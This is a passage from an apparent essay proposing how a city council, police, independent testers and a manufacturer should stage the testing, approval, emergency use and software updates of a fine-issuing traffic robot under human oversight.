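4. The testers run the robot on the real streets, but nobody receives a fine. Traffic officers judge the same scenes without seeing the robot's answers, and the testers publish the failures as well as the average.
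5. If the robot passes, the council votes again and allows a limited release. Two robots work on one street, an officer looks at every fine before it goes out, and the police record how long this takes and how often the officer disagrees.
6. The council decides whether the robot may issue fines without that check. Its permission covers the tested version only, and expires after a year unless the council renews it.

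This sequence gives each group the decision it is best placed to make. The council decides how much speeding or stopping the city should tolerate, while the engineers assess the cameras. The police can object at any stage that the work is unmanageable, and the manufacturer can correct faults before they cost anyone money.

The sequence also takes time, perhaps a year for a robot that only fines drivers. A small town with one blocked bus lane could fairly object to that. Towns could share the specification and most of the test results, and then run only a short local trial. They could also skip most of the sequence for an operator-steered robot that only looks into a building before officers enter, because a person makes each decision. The sequence is justified when the robot will act on people without anyone's approval, and fining them is among the mildest of those actions. For a robot that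 detains people, the council might never allow the last step.

Emergencies need a separate rule. If a gunman is holding hostages, a commander may want to use the bus-lane robot's camera to look down a corridor. The council could allow this in advance, provided that an operator steers the robot, the robot uses no force, and the police report what they did within a few days. The police shouldn't use an emergency to test an autonomous function that nobody has approved.

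Software updates would cause the most disputes. Manufacturers would delay repairs if every update restarted the whole sequence. If no update did, the robot on the street could soon differ greatly from the one that passed. The city could sort updates by their effect on people.

| Change | What the city repeats |
|---|---|
| A corrected street map | The recorded test cases |
| A new camera or detection model | The independent trial and the limited release |
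| A shorter waiting time before a fine | The legal specification, the trial and the council's vote |
| A new function, such as face recognition | The whole sequence |

The independent testers should decide which row a change belongs in, because the manufacturer and the police both save money if it is classed as minor. An urgent security repair can't wait for the testers, so the police could install it at once and have an officer approve every fine until testing is finished.
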